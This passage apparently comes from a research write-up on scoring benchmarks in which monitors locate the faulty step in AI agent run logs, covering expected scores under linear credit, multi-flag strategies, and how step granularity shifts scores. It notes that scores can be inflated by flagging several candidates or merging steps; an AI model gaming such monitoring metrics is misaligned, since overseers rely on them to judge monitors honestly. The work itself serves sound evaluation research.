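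Linear credit still favours the middle step when there are three candidates. If the chances are 40% for step 96, 20% for step 100 and 40% for step 104, naming step 100, the least likely of the three, earns 0.68 on average, while naming either of the others earns 0.60.

If the benchmark allows several flags, the monitor does better to flag all three candidates. This has an expected value of 0.73 after the deduction for steps within reach, compared with 0.49 for flagging step 100 alone. The monitor then reports every step it rates as likely, and its best guess shows which one it would choose. On a benchmark that allows only one answer, such as Who&When, exact match is the only one of the two results that would reveal the compromise.

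### Arbitrary step boundaries

Every distance in the proposal depends on how the log divides a run into steps. Suppose an agent makes five tool calls in each turn, and a monitor flags a point three turns from the fault. The flag scores 0.63 if the log records each turn as one step, but −0.23 if it records each call as a step, because the flag is then 15 steps away. A benchmark designer could therefore raise almost every monitor's score by merging steps.

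This happens in real logs. Zhang and colleagues assembled LongRCA Bench from five sources and kept each source's own events without splitting them further. In the travel-planning run with the misread prices, a monitor that named step 74 instead of step 73 would score 0.88 under the proposal, but it would get full marks if the log recorded the agent's whole turn as a single step.

One remedy is to count each agent turn as one step. The steps in Fine-MFA are similar, since each covers one observation and decision and can contain several actions. Another remedy is to measure distance in text, as INEX did with characters. Text length reflects reading time better than a step count does, but transcripts often contain long tool outputs that a reader would skip, and a single web page could put two neighbouring decisions thousands of characters apart. A benchmark could calculate the score both ways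 and report any monitors whose rankings differ.

Neither remedy makes scores comparable between benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues warn that average run lengths aren't comparable between benchmarks whose steps differ in size, and the same is true of h.
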